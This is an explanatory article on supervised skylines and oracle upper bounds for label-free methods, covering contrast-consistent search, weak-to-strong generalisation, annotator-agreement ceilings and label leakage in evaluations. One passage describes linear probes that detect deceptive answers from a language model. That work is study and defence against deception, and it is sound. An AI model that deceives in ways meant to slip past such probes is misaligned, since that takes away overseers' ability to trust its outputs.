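# Supervised oracles and skylines: judging unsupervised methods against an upper bound

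## What a supervised skyline measures

In machine learning, a skyline is the score of a comparison method that has information the method under test lacks, usually a set of correct answers (labels). Many papers call it a ceiling or an upper bound. Skylines matter most for unsupervised (label-free) methods, which train without labels for the task. AI safety researchers study these methods because they expect to need accurate outputs from language models on questions that people cannot reliably check.

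Suppose a label-free method sorts true statements from false ones and gets 70% of them right. If half the statements are true, guessing gets 50%. Simply asking the language model might get 69%, in which case the method adds almost nothing. A classifier trained on correct answers might get 71%, which would leave the method little room to improve, or 98%, which would leave it much more. The 70% score alone doesn't show which of these is the case. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of work that trains small classifiers on the internals of neural networks, illustrated the same problem by asking whether a made-up score of 87.8 was high or low. He advised researchers to set lower and upper bounds, and called the models that supply them baselines and skylines.

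### Reference points

A neural network processes text in layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each piece of the text. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in an activation vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Training a probe finds these weights and leaves the network unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the network's own weights by training it further on examples of the task. Few-shot prompting changes no weights. The researcher puts a few solved examples before the question, and the network continues the pattern.

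Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC in some papers), is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. It does not depend on the classification threshold. A value of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to a perfect ranking.

The baseline is the score of a simple method that has no more information than the tested method, such as taking the model's direct answer to the question. The skyline is the score of the comparison method that has labels. When that method is a probe or model trained on ground-truth labels, it is called a supervised oracle. Gold labels are labels that an experiment treats as ground truth.

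Take an invented case with a baseline of 60%, a method at 70% and a skyline of 90%.

- Headroom is the skyline minus the baseline, here 30 points. It is the most a method could gain if the skyline is a true upper bound.
- The remaining gap is the skyline minus the method's score, here 20 points.
- Gap recovered is (method − baseline) / (skyline − baseline), here 10/30, or one third.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) defined a ratio of this form called performance gap recovered. They trained a large model on the imperfect labels of a small one. The baseline was the small model's score, and the skyline was the score of the same large model trained on gold labels. The ratio is 1 if the large model does as well with the weak labels as with the gold ones, and 0 if it only matches the small model. When the gap between the baseline and the skyline is small,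 minor changes in accuracy move the ratio a lot. With a baseline of 88% and a skyline of 90%, one percentage point changes it by 0.5.

### Kinds of skyline

For methods that read activations, the usual skyline is a probe trained with labels on the same activations. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels to tell true answers from false ones. They compared CCS with logistic regression, a standard supervised method for fitting a linear classifier, and treated logistic regression as a ceiling because it uses labels. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) kept this ceiling and added a floor, a probe with random weights. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) also uses logistic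 regression as the upper bound.

Other skylines use the labels to prompt or fine-tune the language model itself. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran golden few-shot prompting, in which the solved examples carry gold labels. They also ran a baseline with randomly assigned labels. Both prompts show the model the format of the task, so the difference between their scores isolates what correct labels add. In the weak-to-strong experiments, Burns and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on gold labels, and they describe the resulting score as "everything the strong model knows". Unlike a labelled probe, which measures what one set of activations holds, these skylines measure what the whole model can do on a task.

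Labels can also provide a skyline without training anything, when the experimenter uses them to pick the best of several ready-made classifiers. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, report this kind of skyline alongside one from labelled training. They built linear probes to detect deceptive answers from Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight language model. They trained these probes on simple factual statements paired with an instruction to be honest or to deceive, then tested them on ten varied deception datasets. A generic pair of instructions gave a mean AUC of 0.689. They also wrote instruction pairs for 16 specific types of deception, such as concealment or bluffing, and reported the best-scoring probe for each dataset. This oracle selection reached a mean AUC of 0.797. Probes trained on 80% of a dataset's own labelled examples and tested on the other 20%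 reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

A method can look much better or worse depending on which of these skylines it is compared with. Experimenters selected one probe for its average performance on a small labelled validation set, and its mean AUC was 0.721, a gain of 0.032 over the baseline. That gain is about 30% of the gap between the baseline and oracle selection, which picks the best available instruction pair. It would be about 11% of the gap to a skyline of 0.99 set by the best linear probe.

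Choosing the best probe by its score on the test data also selects partly for luck. To check for this, Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% expected by chance. This is good evidence that the selection reflects more than luck, but in most cases a different probe came first on the second half, so 0.797 probably overstates the approach's performance somewhat.

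Human performance can also serve as a skyline. Belinkov lists it alongside the best published result and a dedicated model trained on the raw text without the frozen activations. Where human judgement defines the labels, researchers can compare a method's score with the rate at which annotators agree with one another. This rate is a loose bound, because a classifier can match the majority verdict of several annotators more often than any two of them match each other.

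### Why a labelled probe bounds a label-free one

Let F be a family of classifiers, such as all linear probes on the activations of one layer, and let A(f) be the accuracy of a classifier f on a fixed distribution of questions. Let f\* be the most accurate classifier in F. A label-free procedure selects a classifier u from F without using labels. Since u belongs to F, A(u) ≤ A(f\*) for any label-free selection criterion.

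Whether u belongs to F needs checking case by case. CCS works on contrast pairs, in which one question is written twice, with "yes" appended to one copy and "no" to the other, giving activation vectors φ⁺ and φ⁻. The CCS probe uses one set of weights θ to assign each copy a probability of being true. It answers "yes" when the first probability is higher, which happens exactly when θ·(φ⁺ − φ⁻) > 0. The logistic regression in the same experiments takes φ⁺ and φ⁻ concatenated as input. It can give identical answers by putting weights θ on φ⁺ and −θ on φ⁻, so every classifier that CCS could find was also available to the supervised oracle.

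An experiment, however, measures only A(s), the score of the probe s that supervised training found, and A(s) may be lower than A(f\*). The skyline works as an upper bound only if the family and distribution are the same and the labels are sufficient and correct. If any of these conditions fails, a label-free method can outscore the skyline.

Because of the condition on the family, a linear probe trained with labels on one layer does not give an upper bound on the performance of a probe on another layer, a nonlinear classifier, or the model's own answers to a prompt.

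The distribution of the labeled examples matters just as much. Canavan and colleagues trained one probe on labeled easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to harder tasks such as grading solutions to mathematical word problems. They rightly counted this probe among the methods under test because its labels came from a different task. Labels from the right task can also be useless if every training example belongs to one class. For example, some of their training sets contained only safe computer commands, so the labels gave no information about the contrast the probe was supposed to detect.

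The number of labels a supervised probe needs has to be found by experiment. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) points out that failed training runs and local minima can leave a trained probe short of the best member of its family, and that only the trained probe's result is visible. On a small dataset, a probe may also overfit by fitting accidents of its training examples. In *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (2023), Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues adapted CCS to ranking tasks, such as ordering countries by size, and computed the supervised ceiling in two ways. In their main experiments, they trained and tested the supervised probe on the same ranking. A probe with hundreds of weights can in principle reproduce almost any order of ten items, so this ceiling can exaggerate how much the label-free probe could improve. When they trained on some rankings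 and tested on others, the label-free probe did not fall far behind the supervised one, especially on datasets with few rankings. They suspected that the label-free probe was less prone to overfitting.

This worry lessens with more data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) describes supervised probes trained on 1,800 examples to estimate how uncertain a language model's answers are. Doubling or quadrupling the training set brought only small gains on test data from the same distribution. For probes of that type, a couple of thousand labels seem to work nearly as well as a larger set, though this may not hold for other tasks.

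Label errors can raise or lower scores. If 5% of test labels are wrong at random, a classifier that is always right scores 95%. Systematic errors are a bigger problem, because a supervised probe can learn them and score higher by reproducing them on a test set with the same errors, while a label-free probe that tracks the truth is marked wrong on those examples.

### Missing information and failed identification

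When a label-free method scores badly, the skyline helps locate the fault. In posing the problem that CCS addresses, Burns and colleagues assume that a small supervised probe on the activations would reach high accuracy if someone had the labels to train it. If a well-trained supervised probe also fails, that assumption is false for those activations. The information may be absent, or it may be present in a form that no linear classifier can read. For example, a linear probe cannot detect whether two independent yes-or-no features agree, even if it can read each one perfectly. Belinkov notes that researchers interpret low probing scores as a sign that a property is either absent or unusable. Stoehr and colleagues add another possibility, that the prompt is so badly chosen that a probe fails even with labels. A better label-free objective of the same kind would not help in any of these cases.

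If the supervised probe succeeds and the label-free one fails, the activations contain the information, but the label-free method has found a different feature. Farquhar and colleagues deliberately created this situation with movie reviews, which label-free methods could sort well into positive and negative. When they added one of two irrelevant words, "Banana" or "Shed", to each prompt at random, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, and several of the methods sorted the prompts by the added word. A plot of the activations still showed a separation by sentiment, but it was less prominent. Researchers call the added word more salient, meaning that the activations represent it more strongly, so a label-free method finds it first. Fixing this requires a better way to identify the intended feature. The probes of Natarajan and colleagues show the same pattern, with near-perfect detection after training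 on labels and a mean AUC of 0.689 for the generic instruction pair.

A high skyline shows only that some readable feature correlates with the labels in that dataset. A probe trained on half of a collection of deceptive answers and tested on the other half may be using wording peculiar to that collection. Part of its score may also come from memorising. Belinkov describes a test for this by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who gave probes a control task with randomised labels, which a probe can solve only by memorising, and subtracted the control score from the real one. The difference tended to be large for linear probes and small for nonlinear ones. This is one reason to prefer a linear probe as the oracle even when a more flexible classifier would score higher.

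### Using labels to evaluate methods meant for unlabelled tasks

Experiments on unsupervised methods simulate tasks for which no labels exist. Researchers choose a task whose answers they know, withhold the answers from the method, and use them afterwards to measure how well it did. Canavan and colleagues specify that during training no tested method may use the true labels of the target task, the proportion of true examples, or knowledge of which distracting features the data contain. Ceilings may be trained with this information, because they are used to measure how much performance is lost without supervision. Researchers then score everything on a held-out test set with gold labels, although no such set would exist for a real task beyond human capability.

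Labels can still leak into an unsupervised method through the choices made around it. CCS finds a direction that separates two groups of answers but does not determine which group is true. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, though they also outlined a way to choose without labels. Using the better assignment makes little difference when a probe is good, but it means that no probe can score below 50%, and a probe that guesses at random on 100 questions will average about 54%. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports CCS with the layer and assignment that gave the highest accuracy against the labels on each benchmark. CCS was being compared with a new method there, so the leak made the comparison harder for the new method. If the new method's layer or assignment had been chosen the same way, its score would have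 been partly a skyline.

Repeated testing leaks information about the answers more slowly. Researchers who check each version of a method against the answers end up fitting the method to them. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated against ground truth many times while developing their weak-to-strong techniques. As a safeguard, they held out their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of their language tasks throughout the project.

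A simulated task predicts performance on a real one only if the two are alike in the ways that affect performance. Canavan and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks are too easy to meet this condition, because they have balanced classes and no feature more salient than truth. A method that scores close to its skyline on such data could fail on an unlabelled task without anyone noticing, since there would be no labels to expose the failure.

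## How earlier language and vision research used upper bounds

By 1992, computational linguists were already placing scores between a lower bound and a human upper bound. Later researchers compared their methods with models trained on labels, and found that several methods described as needing few or no labels had depended on labels during development.

### Agreement between human judges

Word-sense disambiguation is the task of deciding which meaning of a word a passage uses, for example whether a "crane" is a bird or a machine. In *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs*, Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992) wanted to know how well their own programs did this. One program averaged 92% on twelve words that earlier papers had studied, but only 72% on "interest". Other researchers had reported 70% and 72% on that word. Gale and colleagues thought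 it was a hard word, but one of the earlier researchers thought it was easy.

For the lower bound they used a baseline that ignores the context and always gives a word its most frequent sense. They saw no clear way to estimate that sense in advance, so they counted senses in the test set, which they admitted was a cheat. A baseline that couldn't use the test set would have scored the same or a little lower. Their baseline averaged 70% on the twelve words, well below the disambiguation program's 92%, though on the word "issue" the baseline got 96% and the program 94%. On a random sample of 97 words the baseline reached 92%, because 67 of the words had only one sense. On the 30 ambiguous words it averaged 75%.

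The upper bound was the rate at which human judges agree with one another. People write the answer key, so where they disagree, a program's score depends partly on whose answers the researcher uses. Gale and colleagues took one estimate from a 1990 experiment by Julia Jorgensen, in which nine subjects sorted cards by word sense. Each card had a sentence containing one of twelve common nouns. Agreement averaged 68%, below the 75% baseline, so it would have been hard to show with such a task that any program beat the baseline.

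Gale and colleagues therefore looked for an easier task. Five judges (the three authors and two colleagues) read 82 pairs of encyclopedia excerpts that shared an ambiguous word, and decided whether the word had the same sense in both. On average a judge agreed with the majority 96.8% of the time. This is slightly high because each judge's own vote counts towards the majority, and comparing the judges in pairs gives about 94%. Gale and colleagues called the gap between the baseline and the judges' agreement "dynamic range". However, the two bounds come from different tasks, because the 96.8% is for comparing two uses of a word and the 75% baseline is for picking a sense for one use.

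In part-of-speech tagging, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, the baseline was about 90% and the upper bound, set by how often judges agreed, was about 95%. Most programs already scored close to 95%, so a better tagger could hardly have shown its advantage.

Gale and colleagues described a limit on how well they could measure performance, which they also called a "ceiling." Many later papers made the stronger claim that no program can agree with a human judge more often than a second judge does. In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, Boguslav and Cohen (2017) searched for a source that established this, with help from a professional literature service, and found none. They found six papers describing 20 systems that had scored above the agreement between annotators.

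A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each annotator gives the true answer to a yes-or-no question with probability p, and their errors are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². If p is 0.9, they agree 82% of the time, but a program that always gives the true answer matches each of them 90% of the time. The ceiling is therefore p, which is higher than the agreement rate. Under the same assumptions, Jorgensen's 68% corresponds to p = 0.8, which would put the ceiling a little above the 75% baseline. This is a rough illustration, since her subjects sorted cards into groups rather than answering yes-or-no questions. If annotators tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement goes up and the formula overestimates their accuracy.

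Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the same effect in simulations. They measured agreement with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of positive answers that are correct) with recall (the share of actual positives found). Two simulated annotators labelled examples with some randomness, and a logistic regression learned from their labels. The model agreed with the annotators at an F1 of 0.67, while the annotators agreed with each other at 0.58. The model did better because it always chose the more likely label, while the annotators sometimes chose the less likely one. It could fall below the annotators' agreement when it lacked information they relied on. Richie and colleagues suspect that some of the confusion comes from the word "ceiling", which some authors may use for a strict limit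 and others for a rough prediction that low agreement between annotators goes with low model scores.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) uses "oracle" to mean the true label, which nobody observes, rather than a trained model. Researchers can measure how often annotators agree with one another, but they can't directly measure how often annotators match the oracle label.

A survey of word-sense disambiguation by Bevilacqua, Pasini and colleagues (2021) describes an "80% glass ceiling" set by agreement between annotators. *Breaking Through the 80% Glass Ceiling* (Bevilacqua and Navigli, 2020) reported the first system to pass it on the combined English benchmarks. People may still do better on this task. *Inspicio* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation in which the best language models came close to specialised supervised systems but trailed expert annotators. Systems could pass 80%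 and still trail experts if that figure measured how often annotators agreed and an expert's accuracy is higher.

### Tuning the comparison model

Semi-supervised learning uses a few labelled examples together with many unlabelled ones. Researchers usually simulate it by taking a fully labelled dataset and removing most of the labels. They then compare the new method with a baseline, the label-only model, which is a network trained only on the remaining labelled examples. A network trained on all the original labels would be a skyline.

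Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, suspected that many label-only models had been poorly tuned. Two earlier papers had trained what appeared to be the same label-only network and reported accuracies that differed by up to 15%. Tuning means trying different hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training, such as the size of each update to the network's weights. Oliver and colleagues used the same network throughout and ran 1,000 tuning trials for the label-only model and 1,000 for each semi-supervised method.

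Oliver and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 4,000 labels kept. One method, the Π-Model, trains the network to give similar outputs when it processes the same unlabelled image twice with random variations. An earlier paper had reported that the Π-Model cut the error rate from 34.85% with labels alone to 12.36%, an improvement of 22.5 percentage points. Oliver and colleagues measured a drop from 20.26% to 16.37%, an improvement of 3.9 points. Nearly four fifths of the difference between these improvements came from their better label-only model. The rest came from the Π-Model, which did worse in their implementation than in the original. The two papers used different networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

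The best semi-supervised method in the study had an error rate of 13.13%, so unlabelled data did help this network. Oliver and colleagues then looked for the best result they could get without unlabelled data. A larger network with stronger safeguards against overfitting reached 13.4% from the same 4,000 labels. They also tried transfer learning, training their standard network first on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by object category, and then on the 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. The error rate was 12.09%, lower than that of any semi-supervised method they tested, even though they had not tuned the hyperparameters for transfer. It rose to 12.91% when they removed the ImageNet categories that resembled CIFAR-10 classes. Transfer to a dataset of house numbers did not work well, so the result depends on having a related labelled dataset.

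Researchers also used the labels they had supposedly thrown away to tune hyperparameters. They compared settings on a validation set, a group of labelled examples kept out of training. In the standard house-number experiments, they trained on 1,000 labelled images and tuned on about 7,000. Someone who really had 8,000 labelled images would train on most of them. But small validation sets are too noisy to choose between methods. Oliver and colleagues calculated that it takes nearly 20,000 examples to be 95% confident that a measured error rate is within one percentage point of the true one. Many of the methods in their study differed by about a point or less. When they cut the validation set to a tenth the size of the training set, they could not tell the methods apart.

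### Parsers trained on their tuning examples

Constituency parsing divides a sentence into a tree of nested phrases. Supervised parsers learn from sentences that linguists have parsed by hand, while unsupervised parsers learn from plain text. Researchers had nevertheless used the 1,700 hand-parsed sentences of a standard *Wall Street Journal* development set to choose hyperparameters for several unsupervised parsers or decide when to stop training them.

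Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020), in *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, compared unsupervised parsers with an existing supervised parser given the same labelled sentences, and varied how many sentences there were. The unsupervised parsers used them only for tuning, while the supervised parser used most of them for training and the rest for tuning. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for matching the phrases in the hand-parsed trees.

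| Parser | No labels | 15 labelled sentences | 55 | 1,700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRPN (unsupervised) | 42.4 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 44.9 |
| DIORA (unsupervised) | 46.6 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 48.0 |
| Compound PCFG (unsupervised) | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| ON-LSTM (unsupervised) | 39.0 | 51.5 | 51.1 | 52.0 |
| Supervised parser | – | 42.1 | 55.5 | 81.2 |
| Supervised parser with extra techniques | – | 53.4 | 61.2 | 85.1 |

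Without labels, ON-LSTM was the worst of the four unsupervised parsers. Tuning it on 15 labelled sentences raised its score by 12.5 points and made it the best of the four. Another 1,685 labelled sentences added only half a point.

The supervised parser made much better use of a large set. With 1,700 sentences it was 29 points ahead of the best unsupervised parser. With 15 sentences it was behind ON-LSTM until Shi and colleagues created new training sentences by swapping phrases between existing ones and added self-training, in which a parser labels new sentences and a fresh parser learns from those labels. Self-training also helps unsupervised parsers, so the table slightly favors the last row. On a different set of test sentences, with 15 labeled sentences and self-training for both, the supervised parser scored 56.6 and ON-LSTM 52.1.

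Shi and colleagues call the supervised parser a baseline, which fits when the unsupervised parsers have been tuned on the same labelled sentences. For a parser developed without labels, the supervised parser is a skyline. They recommend that researchers either tune without labels, or use as few as possible and report how well a supervised parser performs with the same labels.

Even the 85.1 is hard to interpret as a measure of how much an unsupervised parser could improve. As with systematic label errors, a supervised parser can learn the arbitrary decisions that linguists made when they drew the trees, and an unsupervised parser can lose marks for an equally sensible division. Shi and colleagues suggest checking for this by testing parsers on practical tasks such as machine translation. In *Unsupervised Parsing via Constituency Tests*, Cao, Kitaev and Klein (2020) reached an F1 of 62.8 with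 an unsupervised parser, 7.6 points above the previous best published result. This is still around 20 points below the supervised parser, though differences in set-up, such as vocabulary size, can change these scores a lot.

*Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in weakly supervised learning, which trains models on easily produced but error-prone labels from sources such as keyword rules. The methods it tested barely improved on those labels unless researchers tuned them on correct ones, and on most classification datasets, training directly on about ten correct examples per class worked as well or better. *Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) replicated this result but attributed it to easy datasets. On two harder datasets, with 31 and 77 classes, ordinary supervised training needed more than 1,000 correct labels to match weak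 supervision.

### Label-free image features

Computer vision researchers usually compared label-free training with training on ImageNet labels. According to *A Survey of Self-Supervised and Few-Shot Object Detection* (2021), the standard way to build an object detector, which finds and names the objects in a picture, was to first train the network to classify ImageNet photographs. Self-supervised training replaces the human labels with ones generated from the images themselves. To compare the two methods, researchers train one network each way, continue training both on the same labelled detection data, and test the resulting detectors. The network trained on ImageNet labels serves as the skyline.

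Label-free training passed this skyline on several tasks. In *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (2020), the best self-supervised networks beat the supervised one at detecting objects in Pascal VOC, a standard set of photographs. *RePre* (2022) reports results on COCO, another detection benchmark, using average precision, a score out of 100 for finding objects and placing boxes around them. After equally long pretraining, the supervised network scored 43.7 and a self-supervised method called MoBY scored 43.6. Adding the RePre technique raised MoBY's score to 44.8. On Cityscapes, where the task is to label every pixel of a street scene, the supervised network scored 71.33 and a self-supervised method called DINO scored 72.96. The supervised network was therefore not an upper bound, although the margins on COCO and Cityscapes were small.

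Some of the larger margins could come from extra training images. *Self-supervised Pretraining of Visual Features in the Wild* (2021) reports a lead of 1.5 to 2 points on COCO for self-supervised networks, but those networks trained on a billion Instagram images and the supervised ones on ImageNet. The same paper has a fairer comparison on image classification, with networks of the same design trained on ImageNet with and without labels. The features learned without labels transferred better to four other datasets, including photographs of plants, animals and places.

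The supervised network can do worse than an unsupervised one because its labels were made for a different task. An ImageNet label gives the category of a photograph, but a detector must also locate each object. *Efficient Visual Pretraining with Contrastive Detection* (2021) found that a network trained on ImageNet labels did well after short pretraining but soon stopped improving on other tasks, and concluded that the labels "only partially inform downstream tasks". Label-free methods have also beaten labelled comparators on language models, for reasons specific to those experiments. ImageNet labels may not be necessary for detection. *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training* (2020) cites earlier work in which a network that started from random weights, with enough protection against overfitting, beat one pretrained on ImageNet.

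Improvements in self-supervised training did not carry over to every task either. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Instance Localization for Self-supervised Detection Pretraining*, noted that progress on classifying images had often come with worse results on object detection. They pasted image fragments onto backgrounds and trained a network to identify each fragment given its bounding box. The network was worse at ImageNet classification but better at detection.

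## Contrast-consistent search and its supervised ceiling, 2022

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, answers yes-no questions from a language model's activations without using labels. Its average accuracy was 71.2%, well below the 83.7% of its supervised skyline, a probe trained on labels. In computer vision, by contrast, label-free training sometimes beat its supervised skyline.

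Burns and colleagues wanted to avoid labels because the usual ways of training a language model can teach it to produce false text. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and a model trained to write text people rate highly may make errors the raters can't detect. *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (Burns, 2022) gives the example of a future model that predicts news articles from their publication dates very well. Burns expected such a model to know more about the world than any person, so people could not reliably label its claims.

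A method that uses no labels may work equally well on questions people can answer and on questions they can't, so Burns argued that success on the answerable ones is some evidence about the others. He also ruled out using the model's own answers, because a language model's output is largely a prediction of what a person would write. But he acknowledged that current models may represent only what people would call true, while a more capable model might also represent what it has worked out for itself. A method that succeeds on current models could then find human opinion in the more capable one.

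### How CCS works

CCS starts from contrast pairs, which can be built from any question with two mutually exclusive answers. For the review "I loved this movie", both statements in the pair contain the question of whether the sentiment is positive or negative, but one ends with "positive" and the other with "negative". For news articles, which have more than two possible topics, Burns and colleagues paired the correct topic with a randomly chosen wrong one and put the two in random order. They needed labels to write these questions, but the random order hid the answers from CCS.

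The language model processes each statement, and CCS takes the activations for the last piece of text. This gives two vectors for each question, φ⁺ and φ⁻. They differ because one statement is true and the other false, and also because the statements end in different words. To remove the effect of the words, CCS averages the activations of all the statements with the first ending (μ⁺) and all those with the second (μ⁻), and subtracts each average from its own group:

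z⁺ = φ⁺ − μ⁺ and z⁻ = φ⁻ − μ⁻

Burns and colleagues also rescaled the activations, which they found less important. The probe then turns each normalised vector into a probability that the statement is true:

p⁺ = σ(θ·z⁺ + b) and p⁻ = σ(θ·z⁻ + b)

Here θ is the set of weights, b is a constant, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Training looks for the θ and b that minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

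- Consistency loss: (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))². A statement and its opposite should have probabilities that add up to 1.
- Confidence loss: min(p⁺, p⁻)². One of the two statements should have a probability near 0.

Each loss alone has a useless solution. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has zero consistency loss, and a probe that always outputs 0 has zero confidence loss. The table shows both losses for some possible outputs.

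| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

Roger (2023) points out in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* that a probe giving every statement the same probability can reach a loss of 0.2 at best, when that probability is 0.4. To do better, it has to give the two statements in a pair different probabilities.

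The normalisation matters because a probe could otherwise separate the statements by their endings. It could give 1 to every statement ending in "yes" and 0 to every statement ending in "no", which makes both losses zero without using the question. After normalisation, both groups of vectors average to zero, so θ·z + b averages to b in each group. No linear probe can then be positive for every "yes" statement and negative for every "no" statement, because b would have to be both positive and negative.

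Burns and colleagues added the confidence loss to rule out the constant answer of 0.5, but later work found that it does more than that. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on Llama 2 7B, an open-weight language model, with a slightly modified confidence loss. On five datasets where CCS did well, accuracy was 87% to 100% with both losses, 81% to 100% with the confidence loss alone, and 60% to 70% with the consistency loss alone. Accuracy stayed low when they replaced the confidence loss with other ways of blocking the constant answer, such as fixing the length of θ.

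Their explanation is that activations barely vary along many directions. A probe along one of these directions is trivially consistent because it gives every statement a probability near 0.5. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions with more variation, which in contrast pairs often include the truth of the statement. However, CCS favours salient features even when the intended feature is less salient.

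Training results also depend on the random starting weights. On one dataset, Schouten and Bloem measured a mean accuracy of 71% over 30 starts, with a standard deviation of 14 points. Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times and kept the one with the lowest loss, which can be computed without labels.

To answer a question, CCS averages two estimates of the probability that the answer is "yes", p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, because training makes them only roughly equal. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.3, the average is 0.8, and CCS answers "yes" because this is above 0.5.

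### Choosing which side means true

Reversing the signs of θ and b turns every probability p into 1 − p. The consistency loss does not change, and neither does the confidence loss when p⁺ and p⁻ add up to 1. A probe that detects falsehood therefore fits the training objective about as well as one that detects truth, so Burns and colleagues needed labels to choose between them.

They propose using combined statements to work out, without labels, which side of the probe means "true". If CCS puts statements A and B on opposite sides, one must be true and the other false, so "A and B" is false and "A or B" is true. The side where the probe puts "A and B" is therefore the false side, provided the language model can handle combined statements. The paper did not test this, but *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky et al., 2023) later used logical conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised.

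Reporting the better of a probe's two readings adds only about two points to random guessing on 400 test questions. It helps an untrained probe much more, because any single direction may line up with the answer by chance. Roger found that random probes averaged 75% on some easy datasets. A review posted under Burns's essay objected that the other methods in the paper could not adjust anything on the test set, and that doing so weakened the claim to use no labels. The reviewer had not rerun the experiments, but reported from others' work that a fairer comparison noticeably lowers the headline numbers, though the results broadly hold.

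### Models, datasets and baselines

Burns and colleagues tested six language models. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are designed to represent text rather than generate it. GPT-J generates text one piece at a time. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 have an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that writes the answer. UnifiedQA and T0 are versions of T5 trained further on question answering and other tasks.

The ten datasets covered the sentiment of reviews, the topic of articles, whether one passage implies or answers another, the endings of stories, cause and effect, general questions and everyday physical reasoning. Burns and colleagues balanced the labels, so that each answer was correct about half the time. They sampled 1,000 examples from each dataset except COPA, a set of cause-and-effect questions that has only 500. They used 60% of each dataset for training and 40% for testing. They also wrote about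 nine prompts per dataset, each wording the questions differently, and averaged the scores over them.

The simplest baseline was zero-shot prompting, which takes whichever answer the language model considers more probable. Models often favor one answer regardless of the question, so Burns and colleagues also ran a calibrated version that shifts the threshold until the model gives each answer half the time. This raised accuracy by about five points. The calibration requires knowing that the two answers are equally common, information that Canavan and colleagues later withheld from the methods they tested.

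RoBERTa and DeBERTa can't easily answer questions by prompting, so Burns and colleagues fine-tuned them on a labelled dataset, not one of the ten, about whether one sentence implies another. They used the fine-tuned models for CCS as well. To check whether CCS needed the fine-tuning, they ran it on Amazon reviews using a DeBERTa that had not been fine-tuned. CCS scored 93.7%, about the same as with fine-tuning, while the calibrated baseline scored 71.6%.

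### Logistic regression as the ceiling

For the skyline, Burns and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each dataset's labelled training examples. Its input joined z⁺ and z⁻, the same normalised activations that CCS used. In an appendix, they called the result "the ceiling of all possible methods".

That claim is too strong, because a linear probe on one layer doesn't set an upper bound on the accuracy of other layers or of the model's own answers. The main results come from the last layer, but CCS did better on middle layers for T5 and UnifiedQA. For T0, the calibrated baseline and logistic regression both scored 90.5%, so the model's own answers already matched the supposed ceiling.

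The skyline may also be too low. GPT-J's activations have 4,096 numbers per statement, so the joined input has 8,192, while each training set had at most 600 different questions. With so many more weights than questions, logistic regression may have overfitted, in which case the gap between CCS and the true upper bound was larger than reported.

According to *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, an unsigned list of errors in the published code, the code normalised the activations before separating training examples from test examples. The test activations therefore affected the averages, although the test labels didn't.

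### Results

The table gives the accuracy of each method as a percentage, averaged over all datasets and prompts.

| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 60.1 | 68.6 | 53.2 | 55.4 | 76.8 | 87.9 | 62.8 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
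| CCS trained on all datasets at once | 60.1 | 77.1 | 62.1 | 72.7 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 71.5 |
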